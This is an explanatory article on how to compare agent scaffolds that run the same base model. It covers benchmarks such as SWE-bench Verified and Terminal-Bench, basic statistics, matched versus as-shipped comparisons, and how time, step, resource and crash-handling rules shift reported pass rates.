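# Comparing agent scaffolds that share a base model: fair conditions, prompts and repeated runs

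## What a scaffold is, and the inference from a higher score

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, running commands, reading files or searching the web. It consists of a base model and a scaffold. The base model is the language model, in one version and with one set of reasoning and sampling settings. The scaffold is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the prompts, the tools, the loop that calls the model repeatedly, and the rules for what stays in its context. One base model can run in many scaffolds, and developers publish benchmark scores for theirs. Two scores alone aren't enough to tell which scaffold is better, though readers tend to assume it is the one with the higher score, and sometimes they are right.

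Scaffolds go by several names. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, while Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, use "framework" for the same thing. An *evaluation* harness is the separate software that hands out the test tasks, records the attempts and grades them.

### What the model does alone

A base model turns text into text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software translates the prompt into tokens, integers that index into the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens, which software translates back into text. If that text is a command for listing a directory, other software has to run it. The model itself keeps no memory between calls, so each prompt has to include any information from earlier steps that the model needs. Every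 model also has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for input and output together, which limits the length of the prompt.

The scaffold supplies the parts of an agent that the base model lacks. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists these parts as prompts, memory, tool interfaces and parsers. A parser is the code that reads the model's reply and finds the requested action in it. If the model writes a command with a misplaced quotation mark, a strict parser counts a failed tool call, while a permissive one recovers the command. The same reply from the same model can therefore cause an attempt to fail in one scaffold but not in another.

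### One trial, step by step

A trial is one attempt at one task. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) includes a complete trial run in the first version of mini-SWE-agent, a very small scaffold. The task was to test the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The task also required finding which starting number up to a million gives the longest sequence.

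The scaffold opened with two messages. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a scaffold sends before the task, required every reply to contain some reasoning and then exactly one block with a shell command. The second message contained the task, a recommended six-step workflow, some rules, the name of the operating system, and sample commands for creating and editing files.

In its first reply, the model gave a command to list the files in the directory. The scaffold extracted the command, ran it, appended the output to the history and sent the whole history back to the model. In its second reply, the model searched the files for existing Collatz code and found none. In its third, it wrote and ran a Python script, which gave 837,799 as the starting number, with a sequence of length 525. In its fourth, it printed a fixed completion phrase. The scaffold checks each command's output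 for that phrase and stops the loop when it appears. The model used two of its four replies to look for code that a puzzle like this doesn't need, though the first step of the recommended workflow includes such a search.

When a reply breaks the required format or a command runs too long, mini-SWE-agent adds an error message to the history and calls the model again, so the trial continues. The trial ends if it reaches its limit on cost or number of steps.

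Most scaffolds also send a list of tool definitions at the start. According to Bolin, Codex's request has fields for instructions, tools and input. Each tool has a name, a description and the parameters it takes. In the input field, the user's message comes after notes on file permissions and the working directory. The model can then answer with a structured tool call, so the scaffold doesn't have to extract a command from prose. The loop repeats until the model sends a reply without a tool call, which counts as the final answer.

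A limit on turns can cut this short before the task is done. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a session in which a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. In the first turn the agent runs the tests, and three fail. In the second it reads the two relevant files. In the third it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which now pass. The agent then reports the fix in a closing message. With a cap of two tool-using turns, the session would have stopped before the edit, and the trial would have failed even though the model and its first two turns were the same.

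### From a hundred lines to three roles

Scaffolds vary widely in size. The agent class at the core of mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python, according to the *mini-swe-agent* entry on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Its only tool is the bash shell. Its history is linear, meaning that each step adds to the list of messages and nothing is ever removed. Every command runs in a fresh process, so changing directory in one step has no effect on the next. The SWE-bench team, which also built this scaffold, runs all models in it when the aim is to compare models, because a scaffold this small has little in it that could affect the results.

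Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is at the other end. It has separate tools for reading, editing and searching files, for running commands and for using the web. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes many other features. At the start of a session, the scaffold loads a file of project instructions and up to 200 lines of notes saved from earlier sessions. When the context window fills up, it replaces the conversation with a summary, which can lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. It can start subagents, each of which works in its own context window and returns only a summary. Permission rules determine which actions need the user's approval. Each of these design decisions could raise or lower a score, and a user who installs the product gets all of them at once.

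A third kind of design splits the work among roles. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested a scaffold in which the same base model plays three roles. The planner writes a short list of next steps and has no tools. The actor follows the plan with a shell, Python, web search and a text editor. The rater, or reviewer, checks the answer and returns a verdict of done or not done, with a reason if more work remains. The model's role in each call depends mostly on a role instruction, the part of a prompt that assigns the model a job or persona. The rater's prompt, for instance, begins "You are an evaluator."

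Anthropic has built a similar trio for writing whole applications. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification, a generator builds the features, and an evaluator clicks through the running application and sends back the bugs it finds. The three exchange work through files.

### The benchmarks

Four benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of grading, come up again and again in comparisons of scaffolds.

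SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects, which human annotators checked for clear descriptions and correct tests. The agent gets the bug report and the code, and it passes if its change makes the failing tests succeed without breaking others. GAIA has 466 questions for a general assistant, at three levels of difficulty. They require web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Researchers mostly use the 165 validation questions, whose answers are public. *DeReAct* (2026) describes the scoring as a "quasi-exact match" with the reference answer.

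Terminal-Bench evaluates agents on command-line tasks, such as compiling code or configuring a system. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes version 2.0 as having 89 tasks, each with an instruction, a container (a sealed-off computing environment), a set of tests and a reference solution. τ-bench simulates customer service in areas like retail and airline booking. A second language model plays the customer while the agent handles the request.

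### Counting and basic statistics

A configuration is one model in one scaffold with fixed settings. A run is one pass of a configuration through the whole task set, with one trial per task, and a rerun is another run with nothing changed. In Starace's design, five models in three scaffolds make 15 configurations, and three runs of each over 139 GAIA questions come to 6,255 trials.

The pass rate is the share of trials that succeed. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports a starting pass rate of 58.33% on a 36-task subset of Terminal-Bench, or 21 solved tasks. Differences between pass rates are measured in percentage points. A rise from 58% to 62% is four percentage points, but it is also about 7% more solved tasks, which can make the same gain sound larger. One more solved task raises the pass rate more on a smaller set. It adds 2.8 points on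 that subset, 1.1 on the full Terminal-Bench and 0.2 on SWE-bench Verified.

The standard deviation measures how spread out a set of numbers is around its average. Suppose five runs of one configuration give 60%, 61%, 62%, 63% and 64%. The average is 62%. The squared distances from it are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which sum to 10. Dividing by four (one less than the number of runs) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points.

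A 95% interval is a range around an estimate that expresses its uncertainty. If researchers repeated the whole study many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. For the five invented runs, the usual formula gives an interval of roughly 60% to 64% for the configuration's long-run average. This interval reflects only chance variation between runs. Starace computed intervals by repeatedly redrawing the questions at random, so they also reflect chance in which questions the benchmark contains. Two 95% intervals can therefore measure different kinds of uncertainty, depending on what the researcher imagined repeating.

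A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. *DeReAct* compares a scaffold that adds a critic, among other parts, with a plain loop around the same model. With Anthropic's Sonnet model on GAIA, the larger scaffold scored 4.2 points higher. To get a p-value, the researchers randomly swapped the two scaffolds' results, task by task, 10,000 times and counted how often the gap was at least that large in either direction. This happened about one time in six, for a p-value of .17. Many researchers call a result "statistically significant" only if the p-value is under .05, so this gap doesn't qualify. That doesn't mean the two scaffolds are equally good, or that there is a 17% chance they are, though both misreadings are common.

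A confound is a difference between two groups, other than the thing under test, that could itself explain the result. Task difficulty was a confound in earlier studies, which found that agents' longer attempts fail more often. Hard tasks produce both long attempts and failures, so this finding doesn't show that an agent that keeps going has gone off track. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 9,374 recorded attempts by 19 agents at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. When they compared attempts at the same task, longer attempts failed less often.

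Whether a difference between two scaffolds is a confound depends on the claim. Suppose one scaffold has a reviewer and allows 100 steps, and another has no reviewer and allows 50. The step limit is a confound if the claim is that the reviewer helps, but it may just be part of the scaffold if the claim is only that the first scaffold as a whole beats the second.

### The inference

Suppose a team runs two scaffolds once each on SWE-bench Verified, with the same base model. Scaffold A passes 310 of the 500 tasks (62%), and scaffold B passes 290 (58%). The team concludes that A is the better scaffold.

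Nobody disputes the counts, but the conclusion follows from them only with four premises that the team has not stated.

1. "Better" has a fixed meaning. The counts rank A and B by the share of tasks that each passes in a single attempt. If A costs five times as much per task, or if B's failures are easier to spot and repair, somebody choosing a tool could reasonably prefer B. People also compare scaffolds with different aims, and a comparison that serves one of them may be useless for another.

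2. Nothing relevant but the scaffold differed. Sharing a base model goes some way towards this, but not all the way, since the team may have given A more time, or spent a month tuning A's prompts and an afternoon on B's. Zhu and colleagues compare the problem to testing two wing shapes by mounting them on different aircraft and flying them in different weather. Their own concern is the reverse case, in which the scaffold has to stay fixed so that models can be compared, but the logic carries over.

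3. The gap is larger than a rerun would produce. Language models don't give the same output every time, so a second run of A would probably not pass exactly 310 tasks. If A's own reruns commonly moved by 20 tasks, a lead of 20 over B would mean little. The totals alone can't settle this. They don't even fix how many tasks the scaffolds disagree on: A might pass everything that B passes and 20 tasks more, or the two might differ on as many as 400.

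4. The result holds beyond this model and these tasks. "A is the better scaffold" is a general statement, and the evidence for it is 1,000 trials with one model on bug fixes in Python projects. A stronger model might not need whatever help A provides, and a feature that suits bug fixing could get in the way of customer service.

The effect of a failure depends on where it occurs. If "better" has no agreed meaning, the conclusion is too vague to be right or wrong. If something besides the scaffold differed, the gap may be real but wrongly credited to the scaffold. If variation between runs could have produced the gap, there may be nothing to explain. If the result doesn't carry over to other models and tasks, the team can still say that A did better with this model on these bugs. That claim is narrower than the original, but it is enough for a user who has the same model and similar bugs to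 fix.

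## Which question a comparison answers

A fair comparison of two scaffolds may leave each with its own prompt or give both the same one, depending on the question the team is asking. Suppose scaffold A ships with a long system prompt that its developers polished for months, while B's prompt is three sentences long. If the team is deciding which scaffold to install, it needs to leave both prompts alone, because the prompt comes with the product. To find out whether A's reviewer is worth copying, the team needs to use the same prompt in both, because a difference in results could otherwise come from the prompts.

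### Four aims

People compare agents for at least four reasons, and each requires different things to stay the same.

| Aim | Type of comparison | What stays the same | What may differ | What a higher score supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a product | As-shipped | Base model, tasks, grading, outer limits on time and money | The whole scaffold, with its developers' own prompts, tools and defaults | This version of this scaffold did better with this model |
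| Credit one design feature | Matched | All of that, plus every other part of the scaffold | The named feature | The feature helped inside this scaffold |
| Find what a model can do at its best | Best-effort | Base model, tasks, grading, and the effort spent on tuning each scaffold | Whatever the tuning changes | The model can do at least this well |
| Rank models | Shared scaffold | Scaffold, tasks, grading, limits | The base model | This model did better in this scaffold |

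When the aim is to rank models, the scaffold affects the scores but is not what the comparison is meant to measure. A high best-effort score shows that the model can do the tasks, but a low one may only show that nobody has found the right scaffold yet.

In a second 2026 paper, *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues offer a rule for deciding what has to match between runs. Researchers first declare the candidate, the thing they are comparing, and list its components. Any other difference between the runs is a confound unless the researchers are varying it on purpose.

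Whether prompts and planning schemes must match depends on the candidate being compared. If the candidate is a base model, every model has to get the same system prompt and planning scheme, or equivalent ones. A better planning scheme is an advance, but it doesn't show that the underlying model is more capable. If the candidate is a complete agent, its prompt and planning scheme are part of it and may differ from a rival's. In either case, some instructions belong to the benchmark, such as a role that a customer-service test assigns to the agent or an output format that a tool-use test requires. Worked examples, planning routines and rules for retrying belong to the scaffold.

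Zhu and colleagues discuss only models and complete agents as candidates, but the rule extends to a single feature. If the candidate is a planner, its instructions are added or removed with it, and all other instructions stay the same. Using word-for-word identical prompts would be a mistake, because the version without a planner would still be told to update a plan it doesn't have.

### Crediting one feature

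In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran matched comparisons using a coding scaffold they wrote from scratch. They kept its loop fixed and varied context management, planning and tools. Five ways of managing context at four window sizes made 20 settings. One more setting removed planning, and another replaced the file, search and web tools with bash alone. They tested all 22 settings on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1 with four models: three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral Medium 3.5. This made 176 combinations.

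Without context management, a trial ended as soon as its history exceeded the context window. The other four strategies deleted old tool outputs, summarised old messages, or did both. They raised the average pass rate on SWE-bench Verified by 35.7 percentage points with a window of 32,000 tokens, but by only 2.7 points with 128,000. The share of unmanaged trials that exceeded the window fell from 78.7% at the smaller size to 8.7% at the larger, which explains most of the change. Even with perfectly matched conditions, a study that tested a single window size would have reported a gain that was badly wrong for other sizes.

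One strategy also stored the deleted outputs so that the model could retrieve them. Across 32 comparisons, it beat plain deletion 15 times, lost 14 times and tied three times. Most models almost never retrieved anything. In an as-shipped comparison, a product with this feature could easily have won for some other reason, and readers could have credited the feature.

For planning and tools, the pass rates on SWE-bench Verified and the mean costs per task were as follows, all with the 128,000-token window:

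| Base model | Planning and all tools | No planning | Bash only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 13.6% ($0.02) | 10.2% ($0.03) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 46.6% ($0.25) | 42.4% ($0.35) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 67.8% ($3.31) | 69.4% ($1.11) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 69.0% ($4.65) | 45.4% ($1.72) |

Planning nearly doubled the smallest model's pass rate. Without planning, its median attempt shrank from 40 turns to five, and 68.6% of its attempts ended before it had edited any file, compared with 27.8% with planning. For the 550B model and Mistral, planning made no statistically significant difference to the pass rate but cut costs by about 30%, mainly because the models spent fewer turns rechecking finished edits. Whether planning makes the scaffold better for those two models depends on whether the comparison takes cost into account.

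The effect of the tools was even less uniform. The 30B model kept calling tools that no longer existed, which ended 66% of its bash-only attempts on Terminal-Bench. The 550B model did better with bash alone, at less than half the cost. Mistral lost 23.2 points on SWE-bench Verified but gained 6.7 on Terminal-Bench, where it already did most of its work through bash. With only 89 tasks, that gain wasn't statistically significant.

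The planning comparison followed the rule about candidates by removing the planner's instructions, reminders and tool together. The tool comparison was less well matched. Switching to bash alone also changed the system prompt, dropped a check that the model had read a file before editing it, and removed the automatic error check after each edit. Fan and colleagues point this out and attribute the result to the whole interface, not to the number of tools. They ran only one trial per task, so the smaller differences in the table could be variation between runs.

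### Choosing a product, and which version of it

The Chinese AI lab DeepSeek (2026) published an as-shipped comparison with the release of its V4.1 Flash model. It ran the model in eight scaffold configurations, each with its own system prompt, tools and turn-taking rules. It kept the model version, sampling settings, tasks and 500-step limit the same throughout. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, pass rates ranged from 65.5% in the open-source scaffold OpenCode to 74.2% in mini-SWE-agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they ranged from 84.1% in Codex to 90.6% in the Minimal mode of DeepSeek's own scaffold.

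That is most of what someone planning to run this model on similar tasks needs to know, but it doesn't explain why mini-SWE-agent and Minimal mode took the top two places on both benchmarks. Both give the model a single bash tool, so fewer tools may be better. DeepSeek also trained the model in Minimal mode, so the model may have had more practice with that style of working. Practice can't be the whole explanation, since the training also included OpenCode, which came last on DeepSWE. Codex ran with adapted tool definitions, which may have hurt its results. The scores fit several of these explanations, and an as-shipped comparison can't show which is right.

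Products also change while keeping their names. DeepSeek tested its model with four versions of Claude Code, from 2.1.105 to 2.1.259, and the scores differed little, ranging from 68.4% to 69.8% on DeepSWE and from 87.3% to 88.4% on Terminal-Bench. However, DeepSeek had trained the model on several versions of Claude Code, and scores might vary more for a model without that training.

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, found much larger swings in Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding scaffold, which has had about ten releases a week. They ran 35 successive releases twice each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Every run used the same copy of a Qwen model, hosted on their own server, so no silent model update could affect the results. Pass rates ranged from 23% to 39%, with an average of 30.5% and no significant trend. One of the earliest releases had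 the highest score. Token use did trend upward, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. One release used 52% more tokens than the previous day's release but had the same 26% pass rate.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that the swings in pass rate came from changes to the scaffold, because the two runs of each release agreed on 87.7% of tasks. This is too confident. The runs disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, or about six in 50. At that rate, chance alone gives a release's average score over 100 trials a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. The best and worst of 35 identical releases would typically differ by about 10 points. Much of the observed 16-point range may therefore come from rerun variation. The missing upward trend and the rising token use are better supported.

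Qwen Code's pass rate may have stayed where it was, despite so much development, because its developers didn't test for it. They had more than 300 automated tests, but none ran the agent on a coding benchmark, so a release could pass them all and still solve fewer tasks. Developers who do measure benchmark scores can get a different result. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about sports data. Its developers based each update on a diagnosis of earlier failures, and over 30 successive versions the system's score on a fixed test set rose from 78.2 to 89.0. The rise was uneven, and the score peaked at version 19, because a fix for one kind of failure sometimes hurt other tasks.

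An as-shipped result therefore belongs to a version, not to a brand. "Qwen Code scored 39%" and "Qwen Code scored 23%" are both true.

### Ranking models

The obvious way to rank models is to run them all in one scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, accept this "locked" design and a factorial one, in which every model runs in every scaffold. In either case, they call for published scores to come with a description of the scaffold.

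They also ran a small factorial experiment themselves, with three models, three scaffolds and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold had no retries and no context compression. The improved one added both, and the full one added self-checks, detection of repeated actions and the ability to roll back. The pass rates, averaged over two runs, were:

| Base model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
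|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each model comes first in one of the three scaffolds, so with a locked design, the choice of scaffold would have decided which model won. But the scaffolds finish in the same order with every model. The nine numbers therefore support a ranking of these scaffolds much better than they support a ranking of these models.

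Zhang and colleagues express the contrast in variances, which are squared standard deviations, and divide by the number of scores rather than by one less. GLM-5.1's scores have a variance of 29.6 across the three scaffolds, and the average for the three models is 18.5. The average variance from changing the model with the scaffold fixed is 2.4, which is 7.8 times smaller. They take this as support for their thesis that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among comparable leading models.

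But the ratio depends heavily on which models and scaffolds were in the grid. The researchers picked three models close together on a coding leaderboard and deliberately made one scaffold bare. With more varied models and more similar scaffolds, the ratio could have been reversed. They don't claim that it is universal. Some of the changes in rank also rest on small differences. In the minimal scaffold, for example, GLM-5.1 led Kimi K2.6 by a single trial out of 200.

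Using a popular product as the shared scaffold reflects how people really use models. But Zhu and colleagues object that its design may be closely tied to one model, so testing another model in it may measure compatibility more than ability. A simple scaffold isn't neutral either, so a ranking of models always needs the qualifier "in this scaffold".

### What a model can do at its best

Elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model, can shift a forecast of agent capabilities by almost two years. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made forecasts from two sets of scores on SWE-bench Verified. The low-elicitation scores came from 17 models in one simple scaffold, and the high-elicitation scores were other groups' strong results from the public leaderboard. The forecast score for January 2026 was 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation.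 The forecast date for reaching 90% was January 2028 with low elicitation and March 2026 with high elicitation.

The same problem affects safety testing, where underestimating a model could have serious consequences, and it is the background to METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon: the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In its main time-horizon study, METR treated the measurements as lower bounds, because a better scaffold might have improved the same model's results. It spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models. This makes sense for finding those models' limits, but makes it harder to rank them against models whose scaffolds were tuned less.

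METR found that neither Claude Code nor Codex outperformed its default scaffolds with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, although people often suspect that vendors' own products would do better than a research scaffold. One of those defaults is a plain loop of actions and results, and another consults an adviser subagent before every action. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that METR's results reveal little about the best that AI can do in software because METR hadn't tested either product. METR replied that it had, and the post now carries a correction.

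METR's finding may not hold for other tasks. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding work beyond bug fixing, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models did notably better in Codex and Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent. The models also explored, searched and ran code about 1.5 to 2 times as much in those products. On SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, Zhang and colleagues cite scores for Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gain of 9.5 points, whereas the same model in Claude Code showed no clear gain on METR's tasks. METR acknowledges that its confidence intervals are wide, so it may have missed a modest advantage. Still, it isn't generally true that simple scaffolds lower a model's performance or that the vendor's product gives the best results. A tester who wants a model's best performance has to try several scaffolds on the tasks in question.

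### Realism against explanation

The sharpest disagreement is over whether to compare scaffolds as shipped or under matched conditions. One argument for comparing them as shipped is that people use whole products. Developers adjust a product's prompts, tools and memory to one another, and a feature may work only in that combination. A matched comparison can test a scaffold that nobody uses. Fan and colleagues built their scaffold for the study, and they tested planning with only one window size, one way of managing context and one set of tools. They acknowledge that the effect might differ in other combinations.

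Defenders of matched comparison can reply that a good study shows how a feature works, and that this knowledge applies more widely than the score. Context management helped in that scaffold mostly because it stopped trials from running out of context. That explanation probably applies to other products, even though the 35.7-point gain wouldn't, so a developer of a completely different product can check how often its own sessions run out of context and estimate whether the feature is worth adding.

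Critics of as-shipped comparisons also object that they can't show why a scaffold won, so a developer who copies the winner's most visible feature may copy the wrong one. Defenders reply that a buyer doesn't need to know the reason. Zhang and colleagues partly agree with the defenders, even though they want models and scaffolds assessed separately. They write that gains from a better scaffold are real and that it is right for a deployed product to use them.

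That answer is good enough on the day of purchase, but it no longer describes what the buyer has once the product updates itself or they switch to a new model. Without knowing why the scaffold won, the buyer can't tell whether its lead is likely to last and can only run the comparison again.

Researchers can get some of both by changing one feature at a time in a scaffold that people already use. *Beyond the Model* (2026) does this with mini-SWE-agent, adding five mechanisms that can each be switched on or off: a tool registry, context compression, planning, subagents, and skills that load only when needed. Outsiders can modify mini-SWE-agent this way because it is open source. Claude Code's source code isn't public, so they can vary only the settings that Anthropic exposes.

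## Equal tools, limits, budgets and tuning

Even an as-shipped comparison needs some conditions to be equal. Both scaffolds must be able to receive the task and submit an answer. They need comparable machines, time and money, and neither should have been tuned more on the test tasks. A difference in any of these can change the scores even if neither scaffold is better.

### Getting the task in and the answer out

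A benchmark needs an adapter, a piece of code that starts the scaffold, passes it the task and collects the answer. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, measured how much the adapter matters for OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that nobody designed for this kind of test. With GLM-5.1 as the base model, they ran it three times on 350 bug-fixing tasks with each of two adapters. OpenClaw passed 19.3% of the tasks with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with the full one. (An earlier version of the paper gave 19.1% and 73.4%, and those figures still circulate.)

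With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its change as a patch, a strictly formatted list of lines to add and remove. One wrong line number can make a patch unusable, and the grading software couldn't apply 69.1% of them. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark's software generated the patch. Fewer than 1.5% of those patches failed to apply. Of the patches that did apply, about 62% were correct with the minimal adapter and about 72% with the full one. Most of the 52-point gap therefore comes from formatting, although the tasks with usable patches may have been easier. Comparing OpenClaw on the minimal adapter with a coding scaffold that exports its patches properly would have made OpenClaw look bad at fixing bugs.

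Smaller mismatches are harder to notice. In the tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the Pi and OpenCode scaffolds gave the agent a copy of Node, the program that runs JavaScript, that differed from the grader's. In 13 trials, the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy, and the grader then crashed.

Tools also determine what information an agent can reach. Many benchmark bugs come from public projects, so web access can expose the answers, as it did in early trials for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026). Zheng and colleagues blocked the web, but for projects in languages other than Python, they found that the test environment still contained the project's later history, including the correct fix. They removed that history and retested eight models in OpenClaw on 300 tasks. No model's score rose, and Opus 4.7's fell by 8.0 points. They didn't test whether some scaffolds benefit more than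 others from such a leak, but one that encourages the model to search a project's history probably would.

Zheng and colleagues still found large gaps after fixing these problems. They ran seven scaffolds three times with each model, and pass rates ranged from 38.5% to 62.8% with Qwen 3.6-flash and from 71.5% to 81.7% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All seven had the same task message, time limit and grading, but each kept its own system prompt, tools, memory and stopping rule, so the gaps reflect differences between whole products.

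### Time, steps and output

The same time limit can affect two scaffolds differently, because the slower one reaches it more often. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared AI companies' own scaffolds with deepagents, an open-source scaffold that works with many providers' models. It ran Claude Opus 4.8 in both Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and deepagents, and GPT-5.5 in both OpenAI's Codex SDK and deepagents. The test set had 80 tasks, 61 from one organisation's private code and 19 from recent programming contests, with two trials of each.

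Opus 4.8 passed 48.8% of trials in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 passed 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in deepagents. Both gaps are 1.25 points, in opposite directions. The 95% interval for Anthropic's scaffold runs from 10.0 points behind deepagents to 7.5 points ahead, and the interval for OpenAI's runs from 4.4 points behind to 6.9 points ahead. These intervals are too wide to show that the scaffolds are equally good. The Opus 4.8 gap is also an average of opposite results, since Anthropic's scaffold trailed by 9.0 points on the private code and led by 23.7 points on the contest problems. Arjmandi chose that split after seeing the results and treats it as a pattern for a new study to test.

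Arjmandi's software stopped the agent after 20 minutes and graded whatever patch existed. Opus 4.8 ran out of time in 32 of 160 trials in deepagents, and 11 of those passed. In Anthropic's scaffold it ran out of time once, and that trial failed. Counting trials with two other models, 81 trials ran out of time, and 22 of those had a passing patch.

Arjmandi originally planned to count every timeout as a failure. That rule would have lowered deepagents' score with Opus 4.8 from 50.0% to 43.1% and turned its 1.25-point lead into a deficit of more than five points, even though the patches were the same. The better rule depends on how the agent is used. Someone who checks on it after 20 minutes and takes what is there can use those 11 patches, but an automated system that waits for the agent to finish can't.

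Step limits are even harder to equalise. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, capped two open-source scaffolds, Goose and OpenHands, at 40 turns. Their test software had no such setting for another scaffold, OpenCode, and 12% to 29% of OpenCode's trials, depending on the model, went past 40 turns. Even a shared cap would have been only roughly equal, because each scaffold defines a turn in its own way, and one turn may include several calls to the model.

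Scaffolds can also respond differently to the same limit. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, describes an example from *What Does a Harness Buy?* in which Qwen3.8-27B sometimes reached a limit of 32,000 output tokens in the middle of a step. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but in OpenCode the trial ended early, often before the model had written a patch. OpenCode trailed by up to nine points on a pool of 447 tasks, and about half of its gap when running this model was associated with those cut-off replies. OpenCode's users would have the same problem, so the loss belongs in an as-shipped comparison, but it would confound a study of whether OpenCode's tools are worse.

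A tight limit can create most of the difference in score between two setups. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested two configurations of one scaffold on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One kept the full conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the context window filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a window of 20,480 tokens and an eight-minute limit, the second configuration solved 72 tasks and the first solved 43. According to Arjmandi's summary of the study, these changes made almost no difference with a wide window, much like the context strategies that Fan and colleagues tested.

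Researchers can estimate the most a limit could have changed the scores by counting the trials it stopped. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a time limit stopped 0.3% of the trials with a small model, and a limit on tool calls stopped 1.2%. A faster scaffold could therefore have gained at most about 1.5 points by staying within those limits. With a larger model, the time limit stopped 12.6% of trials on one set of tasks, which is enough to create or hide a substantial gap between scaffolds.

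### Machines, faults and the denominator

Agents run programs, so their scores can depend on how much memory and processing power they are given. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource allowances. The strictest setting stopped a task's container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no cap. The pass rate was six percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting, a larger gap than the one between many adjacent leaderboard entries.

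As the resource allowance grew to three times the recommended level, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the pass rate didn't change significantly, because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the pass rate rose by almost four points. The agent could now use approaches that needed more resources, such as installing large software packages. On a task that involves fitting a statistical model, for example, some language models begin by installing the usual Python data science packages, which uses up the memory on a small machine before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and don't need the packages.

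The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten trials each. Anthropic varied the machine, not the scaffold, but a tight limit would presumably hurt a scaffold more if it runs several subagents or large test suites at once. In Arjmandi's comparison, GPT-5.5 had 4 GB of memory in OpenAI's scaffold and 8 GB in deepagents.

When the infrastructure fails during a trial, researchers must decide how to score it. Suppose a scaffold attempts 100 tasks, passes 50, fails 40 and loses 10 to crashed machines. If the researchers count the crashes as failures, the pass rate is 50%. If they drop them, it is 50 out of 90, or 55.6%. An equally good scaffold with no crashes would be expected to score about 55.6%, so counting the crashes as failures would make it look more than five points better.

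Dropping every crash isn't safe either. If the agent itself overloaded the machine, the crash is part of its performance, and removing it rewards wasteful behaviour. Crashes may also be more common on hard tasks, in which case dropping them makes the test easier. *SpecPath* (2026) sensibly treats a missing response from the model provider as an outside fault and uses the first complete attempt that no such fault affected. It counts a timeout, an empty patch or a crash of the agent as a failure. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) counts a timeout as a failed attempt if it happens while the agent is working, but as an infrastructure error with no complete score if it happens during preparation or final grading.

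Arjmandi's main pass rates leave out trials in which the grader itself timed out or couldn't apply the patch. Counting those trials as failures cuts the lead of OpenAI's scaffold from 1.25 points to 0.6. DeepSeek V3.2, which ran only in deepagents, passed 19.7% of the 71 tasks with a usable verdict, or 17.5% of the planned 80 if missing results count as failures.

Missing tasks make scores hard to compare, even when nobody knows how those tasks would have turned out. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could be anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set. If another scaffold scored 69% on all 500, nobody could tell which was better.

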